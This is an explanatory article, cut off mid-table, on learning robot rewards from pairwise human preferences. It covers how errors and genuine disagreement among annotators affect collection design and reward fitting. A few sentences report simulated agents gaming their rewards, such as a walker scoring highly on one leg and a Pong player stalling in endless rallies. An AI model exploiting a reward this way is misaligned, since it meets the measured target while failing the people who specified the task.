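# Learning robot rewards from several people who disagree: collecting and using their preference data

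## Learning a robot's reward from comparisons, and what several people change

Preference-based reward learning is a way of giving a robot its objective. People watch pairs of short clips of robot behaviour and say which clip they prefer, and a program fits a scoring function to their answers. The robot, or more often a simulation of it, then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward at each step, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) to collect more reward over time. The scoring function computes this reward, replacing the formula that an engineer would usually write.

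When several people compare robot behaviours, some of their answers will conflict, either because someone made a mistake or because people want different behaviour. A method that suits one kind of conflict can do harm with the other because of how answers are turned into a reward.

### Why engineers do not simply write the reward

Hand-written rewards go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes two cases from simulation. A robot meant to slide a block on a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car rewarded for high speed on a highway learned to spin in circles. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's reward, and it got a top score while walking on one leg, so the score did not reveal the problem.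 With 200 human comparisons they got a gait that used both legs, though they made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by eye.

A person could instead show the robot what to do, and inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward from such demonstrations. This works badly when the person cannot control the robot well. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, says demonstrations can fall short of what the demonstrator wanted because remote control is clumsy, robots have many joints and people have cognitive limits. Better controls would not help when people want a robot to act differently from how they act themselves. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people want their autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they do.

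A comparison is easier to give, because the person only has to recognise the better of two behaviours. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, and a badly chosen question yields far less. Their example is a car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range of plausible speeds in half, but no human can answer it.

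Learning from rankings goes back to at least 2011, but two papers from 2017 gave the method its current form in robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used a program to compute which pair of simulated driving trajectories to show a person next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced hand-picked features with deep neural networks, and trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using human feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

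### From comparisons to behaviour

The loop has four steps. First, a policy acts and the system records segments, which are short stretches of states and actions. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Second, a person, called an annotator, sees two segments side by side and labels the pair by saying which is better. The contractors in that study needed three to five seconds per answer. They could also call the segments equal or say they could not compare them. The system dropped pairs of the second kind. Third, a program fits a reward model, a function that scores each step of behaviour, so that preferred segments get higher totals. Fourth, reinforcement learning trains the policy on those scores. The improved policy produces new segments, and the loop can start again.

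The third step needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the reward model's scores summed over segment A. Then the chance that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The chance that a person prefers the option with the higher total depends only on the gap between the two totals. It is 50% when the gap is zero and close to 100% when the gap is large. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

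Fitting then means choosing the reward model that makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. With $y = 1$ when the annotator chose A, $y = 0$ for B and $y = 0.5$ for a tie, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \Big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A) \Big].$$

The loss is small when the model gave the actual answer a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a few confident wrong predictions can outweigh many mildly wrong ones.

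Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward between the two options grows, but a tired annotator can press the wrong key even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. They did not measure this rate, and they used the same one for every annotator.

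On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as useful to just as useful as labels from a scripted annotator, a program that always picks the segment with the higher true reward. Human labels did better than scripted ones on one task, which used a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright. Each human result rests on a single run, and an author did the labelling on two of the tasks. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as scripted ones or slightly worse. The paper lists inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run as one possible cause of the shortfall, but does not separate its effect from that of human error.

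### New segments during training, or a fixed dataset

The loop described above is online, meaning that annotators keep answering comparisons while the robot learns. Many later methods start from PEBBLE, a version of this loop built by Lee and colleagues. An untrained policy only twitches, and nobody can say which of two twitches is better, so the robot first explores on its own, with a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. Then annotators answer a batch of comparisons and the program fits the reward model. Next it rescores every step of the robot's stored experience, because the old scores came from an outdated reward model. The policy can then learn from old and new experience together, and after some further practice the next batch of comparisons begins. With a budget of 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched a policy trained directly on the true reward in simulated locomotion.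 Those labels came from a scripted annotator with a single known reward, so the result doesn't show what happens when annotators disagree.

In offline learning, the segments exist before anyone trains a policy, and nobody adds labels as the policy improves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give two reasons to prefer offline learning for real robots. Online learning keeps people in the training loop, and it can expose them or the hardware to unsafe behaviour early in training. *SPLC* (2026), a paper on robots that move through crowds, adds the burden of asking people repeatedly.

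The problem with a fixed dataset of comparisons is that it may lack behaviour the trained policy will later produce. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured part of the task and the policy exploited what it missed. Their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Those comparisons covered only the policy's early behaviour, but a fixed dataset can cover more. Kim and colleagues, for example, drew their segments from random, mediocre and expert behaviour in the ratio 1:2:2.

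When comparisons are collected offline, many people can judge the same segments in any order, and a researcher can refit the same labels with a different method. When they are collected online, the early answers shape the policy and therefore the segments that later annotators see, so a mistaken reward can affect which data is collected next. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, stress this danger for annotators whose judgements differ systematically.

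### Ana, Ben and the cup

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past an open laptop. The reward for each segment of the arm's motion is a weighted sum of two features, speed and clearance from the laptop. Palan and colleagues and Bıyık and colleagues use this linear form, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Segment A is fast and close to the laptop, with 0.9 on speed and 0.2 on clearance. Segment B is slower and farther away, with 0.4 on speed and 0.8 on clearance. Ana cares mostly about speed, and Ben cares mostly about clearance.

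| | Weight on speed | Weight on clearance | Reward of A | Reward of B | Gap | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | +1.4 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 1.7 | 3.6 | −1.9 | 0.13 |

Ana prefers A, but if she answers the same comparison many times, she will choose B about one time in five. Each B answer is a label error, meaning it does not match what she would prefer on reflection. If Ben picks B because he prefers it, he and Ana have a preference difference, a disagreement that would remain even if both took all the time they needed.

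Two people who both have Ana's weights will still give opposite labels on this comparison 32% of the time, while Ana and Ben will do so 72% of the time. A designer who sees a single conflict therefore cannot tell which pair produced it.

Label errors and real disagreement call for opposite treatment. Independent errors average out as more people vote. If five people with Ana's weights vote, the majority picks A 94% of the time, compared with 80% for one of them alone. But labels from equal numbers of people with Ana's weights and Ben's weights settle near an even split, however many the designer collects. Averaging those labels removes the information that a robot in Ben's kitchen would need. A designer who instead treats every error of Ana's as what she wants will fit a reward that matches no real person's preferences, and will spread a small number of labels too thinly.

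*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes most methods as assuming a single underlying reward and treating disagreement between annotators as noise around it. Language research has challenged this assumption more than robotics research has. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews work that traces disagreement to ambiguity, subjective interpretation and plural values as well as to mistakes. In robotics, *PrefMoE* (2026) describes crowd labels as noisy and heterogeneous. It gives the example of a pair of robot trajectories where one annotator prefers the first, another prefers the second, a third calls them equal and a fourth gives no label.

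There is some indirect evidence that the single-reward assumption hurts. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested predicted real crowd labels well, and that choosing questions cleverly did no better than choosing them at random. It suggests that the crowd may have held several distinct preferences. That is plausible, but a crowd with one preference and a high error rate could produce the same poor fit, and the experiment does not distinguish the two.

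### Whose labels, and how many rewards

So far Ana and Ben have supplied labels. They may also be users, the people the robot is meant to serve, but annotators and users are often different people. The contractors who labelled Atari clips for Christiano and colleagues, for example, were not going to use the result. If the annotators are all like Ana and the users include Ben, the robot will still pass too close to his laptop, even if the labels agree. Agreement among annotators doesn't show that users share their preferences. Kim and colleagues borrow the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for the case in which a small group of annotators sets the direction for everyone else.

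A designer with conflicting labels has roughly four options. The simplest is to fit one reward model, called a pooled reward, to all the labels as if they came from one person. This uses every label and leaves only one policy to test. Kim and colleagues object that a shared policy often neglects minority preferences.

The designer can also keep one reward and weight the annotators. Hosseini and colleagues multiply the reward gap by a reliability number for each annotator, which measures how closely that person's labels follow the shared reward. Person $k$ then chooses A with probability $\sigma(\alpha_k (R(A)-R(B)))$. If Ana were in a hurry and her number fell from 1 to 0.5, she would choose A with probability 0.67 instead of 0.80. At zero her labels would carry no information, and below zero the method would treat each choice as evidence for the opposite one. This suits careless or hostile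 annotators, but it can't represent Ben, who has a different reward. On the cup comparison he behaves like someone who shares Ana's reward and has a reliability of about −1.4, so a program with only this comparison would reverse his choice and treat his concern for the laptop as a wish for speed.

Kim and colleagues replace the single objective with a separate reward for each group of users. The designer fixes the number of groups in advance, and the method sorts users into them, fits one reward model to each group and trains one policy on each model. Pooling labels from people with similar preferences helps reduce error while preserving some of the differences between users.

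The most individualized option is to learn a separate reward for each user. Palan and colleagues had 15 people train a seven-jointed arm, and a reaching task took each person about 30 minutes. That was enough partly because the reward was a short list of weights on known features. A neural network would have far more weights to learn from the same few answers. Kim and colleagues also raise a regulatory burden. Powered leg exoskeletons for medical use are regulated devices in the United States, with requirements for software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and a separate learned policy for every wearer would multiply that work.

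The choice affects how the designer collects the data. The methods of Hosseini and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues both require knowing which person gave which label, so neither can use a dataset that stores only the two segments and the answer. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, however, tries to recover distinct directions of preference from anonymous labels.

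## Collecting comparisons from many people

Whether a researcher can tell Ana's mistakes from Ben's wishes depends heavily on decisions made before anyone fits a reward: who answers, what they are told to look for, which answers they can give and what data is stored. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) describe one campaign in enough detail to follow most of it. They built a labelling platform and used it to collect comparisons for 30 simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot hands, driving and Atari games.

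### A campaign from recruiting to quality checks

Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 workers, aged 18 to 45 and from many professions, to label preferences. They chose people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics to imitate the cheap, non-expert labelling a company might buy. Recruitment limits whose preferences can appear in the labels. This group included nobody over 45, for example, so it would poorly represent the users of a robot meant for elderly people's homes.

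Each worker then got a description of the task and criteria for judging it. For driving, the criteria came in order of priority. On a straight road, a car that reaches the end beats one that doesn't, and a car that crashes or leaves the road loses to one that does neither. If that leaves the pair undecided, a car that is more than 3 metres per second faster on average wins. If the pair is still undecided, the car that kept to the lane where the trip ends wins. For the two-legged walker, a robot hopping on one leg loses to one walking normally, even if the hopping robot gets farther. Under that rule, the one-legged gait in PEBBLE would have lost to a normal walk.

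Criteria like these make labels more consistent, but they also settle questions that people might have answered differently. A worker who would rather ride in the slower car that keeps to its lane must still pick the faster one. If the instructions for the cup task were to choose the faster arm unless it touches the laptop, Ben would give the same labels as Ana, and they would not show his concern for clearance. Such labels mostly measure how well people apply a rule. A designer who wants to learn what people prefer needs to ask a more open question and accept less consistent answers.

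The researchers, acting as experts, also gave the workers five example labels for each task, with a detailed explanation. They asked workers to play the Atari game for at least ten minutes before labelling clips from it. The platform then showed the workers pairs of clips next to the task description. Clips lasted about four seconds for walking and maze tasks, a little over three for driving and robot-hand tasks, and two for Atari. A program chose the pairs at random or by a rule, such as picking those on which the current reward models disagreed most.

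The camera angle can keep a person's labels from showing their preference. If the camera films the arm from the side, Ben may not be able to see how close the cup comes to the laptop, so he will judge by speed instead. His labels will then look like Ana's because of the camera angle rather than because of what he wants.

Workers could choose the left clip, the right clip or "equal". The instructions allowed "equal" both when the clips were similar and when a worker could not decide. A tie pulls the two clips' totals together. That is right if Ben finds the extra speed of one clip worth exactly the clearance it gives up, and his tie is then informative about how he trades one for the other, but it is wrong if he couldn't see the laptop. A separate skip button keeps pairs he can't judge out of the fit. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, gave their annotators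 an "I don't know" button that skipped the pair, and their system also moved on if nobody answered within 30 seconds.

For quality control, Yuan and colleagues mixed in a small set of comparisons that experts had already labelled, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on that set. They also checked labels during collection and rewrote task descriptions where workers had trouble. The final dataset has 2,000 comparisons for each of 29 tasks, and another 4,000 for a walking task with a different form of answer.

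### What a filter on agreement with experts removes

To test the procedure, Yuan and colleagues had experts label 300 segments from a simulated left turn at a crossroads. Five crowd workers then labelled 100 segments each under three conditions. In one they saw only the task description, in another they also saw the five examples, and in the last the researchers applied the filter as well. Agreement with the experts rose with each addition, to 98% with the filter.

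This is good evidence that the procedure passes on the experts' standard, at least for one task with a clear order of priorities. It is weaker evidence about the workers' judgement, because the experts chose the criteria, wrote the examples and supplied the labels that counted as correct. Filtering out labels that disagree with the experts also tends to raise agreement with them among the labels that remain.

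The cup example shows what the same filter would do where people want different things. Suppose the experts share Ana's weights and write a check in which half the questions resemble the cup comparison, where one segment is faster and the other has more clearance. The other half are clear-cut, with one segment scoring 0.6 higher on both features, so Ana and Ben each have a reward gap of 3.0 and pick the better segment 95% of the time. The table gives the expected agreement with the experts on this mixed check and on a check made only of clear-cut questions.

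| Annotator | Mixed check | Clear-cut questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, attentive | 88% | 95% |
| Ana's weights, but presses a random key on 30% of questions | 76% | 82% |
| Ben, attentive | 54% | 95% |
| Someone who always presses a random key | 50% | 50% |

A threshold of 70% on the mixed check keeps the careless annotator and removes Ben, whose score is close to that of someone pressing keys at random. On the clear-cut questions, a threshold of 90% would keep both attentive people and remove the careless one. These are long-run rates, and a short check will misjudge some people by chance. A designer who wants to preserve differences in preference should test attention with questions that any reasonable user would answer the same way, such as a choice between a cup that stays upright and one that tips over the keyboard.

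The filter was defensible for Yuan and colleagues because their instructions had already defined what counts as better. Under those rules, a worker who called the slower of two safe left turns better had made an error. But labels collected this way are of little use for studying whether people differ in the driving they want.

### How well the labels trained robots

The researchers fitted a pooled reward to the crowd's labels and trained policies on it offline. They compared these policies with policies trained on a hand-designed reward and policies trained on labels from a scripted annotator that applied the hand-designed reward to each pair. The hand-designed reward for driving had taken several rounds of tuning and had eight terms, including penalties of 40 for a collision and 0.3 for every time step. All three kinds of policy learned from the same driving data with the same algorithm.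 The figures are success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Driving task | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Left turn | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Other cars cutting in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Averaged over all three tasks, policies trained on crowd labels did about as well as those trained on the hand-designed reward, but only because of the left turn. On the other two tasks, the crowd-label policies averaged 0.71 and the hand-designed reward's policies averaged 0.78. In one replay of the left turn, the car trained on the hand-designed reward failed to slow down behind a waiting vehicle and hit it, while the car trained on crowd labels stopped and waited. The crowd's labels probably captured something the hand-designed reward missed, though this shows clearly on only one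 task.

Results on other tasks were also mixed. With the same learning algorithm and the simplest reward network, the average score on nine walking, hopping and running datasets was 73.3 for crowd labels, 73.7 for scripted labels and 81.6 for the hand-designed reward. Crowd labels scored higher than scripted labels on all five Atari games, but on three of them the gap was smaller than the spread between runs. In Breakout, the policy trained on crowd labels scored 33.5, compared with 3.0 for scripted labels and 79.9 for the game's own reward.

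Yuan and colleagues suggest that people can judge a clip as a whole, which a step-by-step formula cannot do. This may be true, but the walking and Atari scores come from the benchmark's own reward, so a policy would get no credit for something the crowd wanted but the benchmark does not measure, such as a quieter gait. Yuan and colleagues list evaluation without a predefined reward as an open problem.

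### Pairs, rankings and ratings

People can also judge behaviour without choosing between two clips. Their effort depends partly on how many clips they watch, and the number of possible answers limits how much the program can learn from one response.

| Form of answer | Clips to watch | Most information in one response |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, with a tie option | 2 | 1.6 bits |
| Ranking of four segments, no ties | 4 | 4.6 bits |
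| Good/bad rating | 1 | 1 bit |
| Pair rated on five attributes, with ties | 2 | 7.9 bits |

Real answers carry less information than this, since people make errors and many answers are predictable. Counting clips also leaves out mental effort, on which the evidence is limited. Annotators for Torne and colleagues gave 30 labels in under two minutes on average, or less than four seconds each, but they were comparing still images. Yuan and colleagues say that rating one segment can be less demanding than comparing two, but they don't report a measurement. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, say that walking in an exoskeleton is so unfamiliar that people find it easier to compare two trials than to give numerical scores, and answer more reliably when they do. These claims can both be true, because one clip is quicker to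 watch than two, but a person with no sense of what a 6 out of 10 feels like needs a second trial for comparison.

Pairs are the usual choice, and a big advantage here is that they cancel out differences in strictness. Suppose a person's chance of calling segment A good is $\sigma(R(A) - c)$, where $c$ is how much reward they require before they approve. Ana gives A a reward of 3.8 and B a reward of 2.4. If her $c$ is 3.1, she calls A good 67% of the time and B good 33% of the time. A stricter person with the same weights and a $c$ of 5 calls A good 23% of the time and B good 7% of the time. Their ratings differ widely even though both want the same motion from the robot. In a comparison, $c$ drops out because it applies equally to both segments.

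Kim and colleagues use good/bad ratings to sort users into groups, but their formula for the chance of a "good" label has no separate threshold for each user. Strict and lenient users with the same taste could therefore end up in different groups, unless the designer adds one or also collects some comparisons.

Ranking several clips yields more information from each person than comparing two, but the annotator has to keep all of the clips in mind. Ordering four clips gives six pairwise comparisons. Because all six come from one person at one time, they also help a program that later has to group choices by the preferences behind them. However, the six comparisons are not independent, since misremembering one clip can make several of them wrong.

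People who disagree about which segment is better may still agree when they compare one attribute at a time. Yuan and colleagues showed workers pairs of walking clips and asked which robot was faster, which took longer strides, which leg it favoured, which held its torso higher and which moved more like a human. Asked about the cup in this way, Ana and Ben should agree that segment A is faster and segment B keeps farther from the laptop. They disagree about how much each feature matters, so a designer can pool their attribute labels and ask each of them separately how to balance speed against distance from the laptop.

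Yuan and colleagues trained a network to score every segment from 0 to 1 on each attribute. Given a target, such as fast with an upright torso, a program labelled the segment closer to the target as better. They then trained a reward model on those labels, with the target as an extra input. The resulting walker changed its speed and torso height when the researchers changed the target during a run. Five evaluators were also asked to pick the most and least human-like of three clips. All five chose the clip of the behaviour trained to be most human-like, and four correctly identified the least human-like one.

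The weakness is that somebody has to name the attributes beforehand. If Ben's real worry is that the cup is too full to carry at that angle, ratings of speed and clearance won't capture that. Some attributes are also subjective, since two people may have quite different ideas of what looks human.

Yuan and colleagues' platform also accepts boxes drawn around important objects and marks on key moments in a clip. These help a robot find what matters in a task but give little information about which outcome a person would choose.

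### Who labels what, and what to keep

Suppose ten people each have time to give 100 labels, or 1,000 in total. In repeated labelling, all ten answer the same 100 comparisons. In disjoint labelling, each comparison goes to only one person, so the 1,000 labels cover 1,000 comparisons. The two datasets suit different purposes.

Repeated labelling shows where people disagree. A near-even split on the cup comparison alone is ambiguous, because ten people who don't much care would also produce one. The pattern across comparisons is more informative, because if all 100 resembled the cup comparison, two people with Ana's weights would agree far more often than Ana and Ben would. We can count agreements only when people label the same comparisons, and how much agreement is enough to draw a conclusion is a separate statistical question.

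Disjoint labelling covers ten times as many comparisons, which helps a neural reward model that has to score states it has never seen. If everyone shares one preference and errors are independent, the fit also averages errors across similar segments, so there is less need for several people to vote on each one. Kim and colleagues give each user a small, distinct set of segments to rate, to cover more behaviour. They can still compare users, but only through a reward model, by checking which group's reward best explains each person's ratings. This inference depends on the quality of the model and on people receiving comparable questions. If Ben happens to get only pairs with equal clearance, his labels can't distinguish him from Ana.

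Kim and colleagues report that their method sorted such users into groups more accurately than the methods they compared it with. They tested it in simulation with artificial label errors, so they knew the true groups. With real people the true groups are unknown, and a set of shared comparisons is one of the few ways to check the sorting.

A designer can combine shared and separate comparisons. Each of the ten people could answer 20 comparisons that everyone sees, 70 that nobody else sees, and 10 repeats of their own earlier questions. This covers 720 different comparisons, nearly three quarters of what a fully disjoint design covers, and any two people can still be compared directly on the 20 they share. The best split depends on how much people differ, which the designer usually doesn't know at the start, so it seems sensible to begin with a small round of repeated labelling.

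Yuan and colleagues describe each stored comparison as a triple of two segments and a label. To weight or group annotators, a researcher also has to store a code for the person who gave the label. The code can be a pseudonym, as long as it stays the same across sessions. Without it, a researcher can see that ten people disagreed on a comparison, but not whether the same people side with each other on the next one.

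Each comparison also needs its own identifier, so that a program can find the labels that different people gave to the same pair. Without one, a pair shown as A and B to one person and as B and A to another can easily end up in the database as two unrelated comparisons.

The dataset has to keep repeated answers to the same question as separate entries. Ana will sometimes contradict herself when asked about the cup twice, and differences between her preferences and Ben's can't explain that. These contradictions are the clearest evidence of error available, although Ana may have changed her mind if there was a long gap between the two answers. Removing repeated rows as "duplicates" deletes this evidence.

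Display order matters because some people favour one side of the screen. Suppose Ana treats the left segment as if it had 0.5 more reward. She then picks segment A 87% of the time when it is on the left and 71% when it is on the right. If the system always puts A on the left, a program can't separate her habit from her taste. If the system shuffles the sides without recording them, the habit roughly averages out but looks like extra carelessness. If it shuffles and records them, a program can estimate the habit and subtract it.

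It also helps to record ties, skips and timeouts separately, along with the time of each answer and the version of the instructions. Yuan and colleagues rewrote their task descriptions during the campaign. After such a change, a worker who seems to have changed her mind may only be following the new instructions.

### Remote crowds and people who must feel the robot

A remote crowd can be very large, and its members can answer whenever they like. Torne and colleagues recruited 109 unpaid acquaintances in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 labels on a phone or computer. Nearly half were aged 18 to 24, and one was over 65. They chose which of two states of a simulated kitchen was closer to the goal of having a slider, a microwave and a cabinet all open. The robot kept training without waiting for their answers.

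The HuGE method limits the harm a bad label can do. A model fitted to the labels estimates how far each state is from the goal. The robot returns to states that seem close and explores from there. It learns its policy by treating every state it reached as if that had been the goal. Wrong labels make the robot explore in poor directions, which slows learning, but they do not change what counts as success. When the researchers added a lot of artificial error to the labels, learning took longer but still succeeded.

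The crowd's labels trained the robot better than synthetic ones did, and also better than 1,670 labels from only four people. Torne and colleagues take this to suggest that a wider variety of annotators does no harm. But the crowd supplied 60% more labels than the four people did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. More importantly, the annotators were answering a largely factual question. Ana and Ben may disagree about how an arm should move, but both can see whether a microwave is open. HuGE handles a crowd's mistakes well but offers little when people disagree about the goal itself. In the real-robot experiments, a single annotator gave about 130 labels for moving objects and 150 for drawing.

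Other preferences cannot be collected online. A lower-body exoskeleton is a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs, and nobody can judge from a video whether its gait is comfortable. In a 2019 study by Tucker and colleagues, people walked in the device, said which of two trials they preferred, and could suggest improvements. The method consistently found settings that the wearers liked. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to tune more settings at once, by searching along one line through the possible combinations at a time. Preferences correlated with objective measures of how dynamic a gait was, but the reward underlying them also differed between users.

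With exoskeletons, every annotator is a user, but each new label requires more walking. Asking several people to label the same comparison is also much less informative, because the same settings can feel different on two bodies. If two wearers disagree about a gait, the cause may be their preferences or their bodies. A device that learns only from its own wearer can suit either person without anyone having to identify the reason. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) and *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) show continued interest in this approach.

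In *Don't Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home*, Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues (2026) collected preferences from 84 people who had lived with Astro, Amazon's wheeled home robot, for at least two weeks. The users marked floor plans to show good and bad places for the robot to wait. A model trained on these marks predicted the users' preferences significantly better than an earlier method that only kept the robot out of walking paths.

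Some of the same researchers had previously asked a crowd where the robot should park, in Bryant, Howard and colleagues' *Teaching a Robot Where to Park*. A remote worker can guess from a picture that a doorway is a bad place for Astro, which may stay in one spot for several hours, but someone who has tripped over the robot knows more. That experience probably makes the labels better, but it also makes the people harder to replace, so a researcher who finds too few labels in the data cannot collect another thousand the same day. The 84 users may have disagreed about what makes a good spot, but Bryant and colleagues fitted one shared model, which pools any differences between them.

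### Judging real arms at seven universities

The studies so far had either many people judge simulations or a few people interact with a real robot. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected many judgements of real robots. Evaluators at seven universities, all using the same model of robot arm, made 612 pairwise comparisons of seven general-purpose policies. The team used the comparisons to rank the policies and did not fit a reward, but the collection method would suit that as well.

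An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and does not learn which ones they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction for the robot and runs the two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. Then they give each run a progress score from 0 to 100, say which run they preferred and explain why in their own words. The researchers let evaluators decide what "preferred" means, whereas Yuan and colleagues used ranked criteria. The server keeps the instruction, the feedback and a recording of everything the robot observed and did.

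Setting up a scene and running a real arm twice takes far more work than clicking on a clip, so for each comparison evaluators run, the project gives them a credit towards having someone else test their own policy. New policies first go to a trained evaluator who can step in before the arm damages something.

Combining the answers proved useful, since evaluators regularly gave both runs the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved faster or more confidently. Ana and Ben disagree in this way. Both would give full marks to an arm that delivers the coffee, so a database with only progress scores would show no disagreement between them. Only the preference and the written reason would show that one cared about speed and the other about the laptop's safety.

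To rank the policies, Atreya and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model with terms for how hard a task is and how well each policy suits it. They estimated these terms from the preferences alone. For a reference ranking, evaluators scored all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total. The extended model came closer to this ranking than the plain one did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

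However, the model has no term for the evaluator, and the design would make one hard to estimate because each comparison comes from a single person, who also set up the scene. If someone at one university always favours the faster arm, the program may treat the pattern as a sign that their tasks suit fast policies, or as chance. Atreya and colleagues have not tested what happens when an evaluator answers at random or misleads on purpose. A second person at the same bench could judge some of the runs too, which would take almost no extra robot time and would show how often two people disagree about the same runs.

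## How consistent annotators are, and how error is told from difference

Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, give a range of 12% to 37% for human error in comparing clips. The range does not describe robot tasks or individual annotators. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites it in choosing error rates for a simulated crowd, most of them between 15% and 40%.

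For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings of a program at different stages of training and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two recordings showed the better performance. They collected six labels per pair, kept the most common answer, and dropped the pair if the vote tied or if most workers were unsure. They counted a kept answer as wrong if it favoured the recording with the lower game score.

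The 12% to 37% is therefore the error rate of a filtered majority vote, and a single worker probably erred more often. If every pair were equally hard and workers erred independently, each worker would have to be wrong 33% to 45% of the time to produce these majority error rates. Some pairs were surely harder than others, which makes workers tend to err on the same pairs, so the true individual rates were probably lower than 33% to 45%. The 12% to 37% range also excludes the racing game Enduro, which had the highest majority error rate, 41%. Each game had fewer than 60 usable labels, so chance could move any game's majority error rate by roughly 10 percentage points.

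For a larger study, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries to compare pairs of clips of a simulated two-legged robot. For each pair, 50 people chose the better example of standing, walking or running. In the first batch, the majority matched a scripted annotator on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

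The remaining 25% to 42% is not an error rate either, because the crowd often answered "equal" and the scripted annotator never did, so even a sensible "equal" counts as a mismatch. The script also applies a reward formula that the crowd never saw. These studies show that conflicting labels are common, but designers who need an error rate will have to measure it on their own task.

### Why people contradict themselves

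Near-equal segments are the most predictable cause of inconsistency. Ana's reward gap of 1.4 on the cup comparison gives her an error rate of 20%. With a gap of 0.2 she would err 45% of the time, although those errors would matter much less. Metcalf and colleagues collected their first batch before the robot had learned anything about the tasks. It moved almost at random, and people agreed little more often than by chance.

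Inattention does not depend on the gap, which is why the clear-cut questions described in the previous section can catch it.

People also give some moments more weight than others. The last seconds of a clip are easier to remember, and one striking event can decide the whole judgement. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used labels from real people to train a reward model that learns how much each step of a segment counts and scores each step in light of the earlier ones. Across four maze tasks, policies trained with this model averaged 49 points, compared with 20 for those trained with a standard reward model and 59 for those trained with the task's own reward. On robot-arm tasks, the gain over the standard model was only from 73 to 75. The maze result fits the idea that people judge by a few decisive moments, but the new model was also more flexible in other ways,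 and the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the improvement.

Fatigue and changing criteria both make a person's answers depend on when she gives them. A tired annotator contradicts herself more towards the end of a session. A person whose criteria change can be consistent both before and after the change, but the two sets of answers conflict. Ana might judge by speed until she sees a clip in which coffee spills, and by clearance from then on. If, on reflection, she would stand by the new criterion, her early labels were the errors. Repeated questions can separate these cases if the designer places some repeats close together and others far apart.

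### Five kinds of error for a scripted annotator

Most methods for learning from comparisons have been tested mainly on scripted annotators, so it matters which errors the scripts make. In *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, the scripted annotator knows the true reward $r$ and chooses between two segments of $H$ steps with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^A,a_t^A) - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^B,a_t^B)\right]\right).$$

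The number β sets how closely the choices follow the reward. When β is zero the choices are random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the better segment approaches 1. The number γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give early steps less weight.

The program skips the question if neither segment reaches a minimum total reward, and answers "equal" if the two totals differ by less than a threshold. Otherwise it draws a choice from the formula and then flips it with probability ε.

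| Error type | What the scripted annotator does | Setting in the tests |
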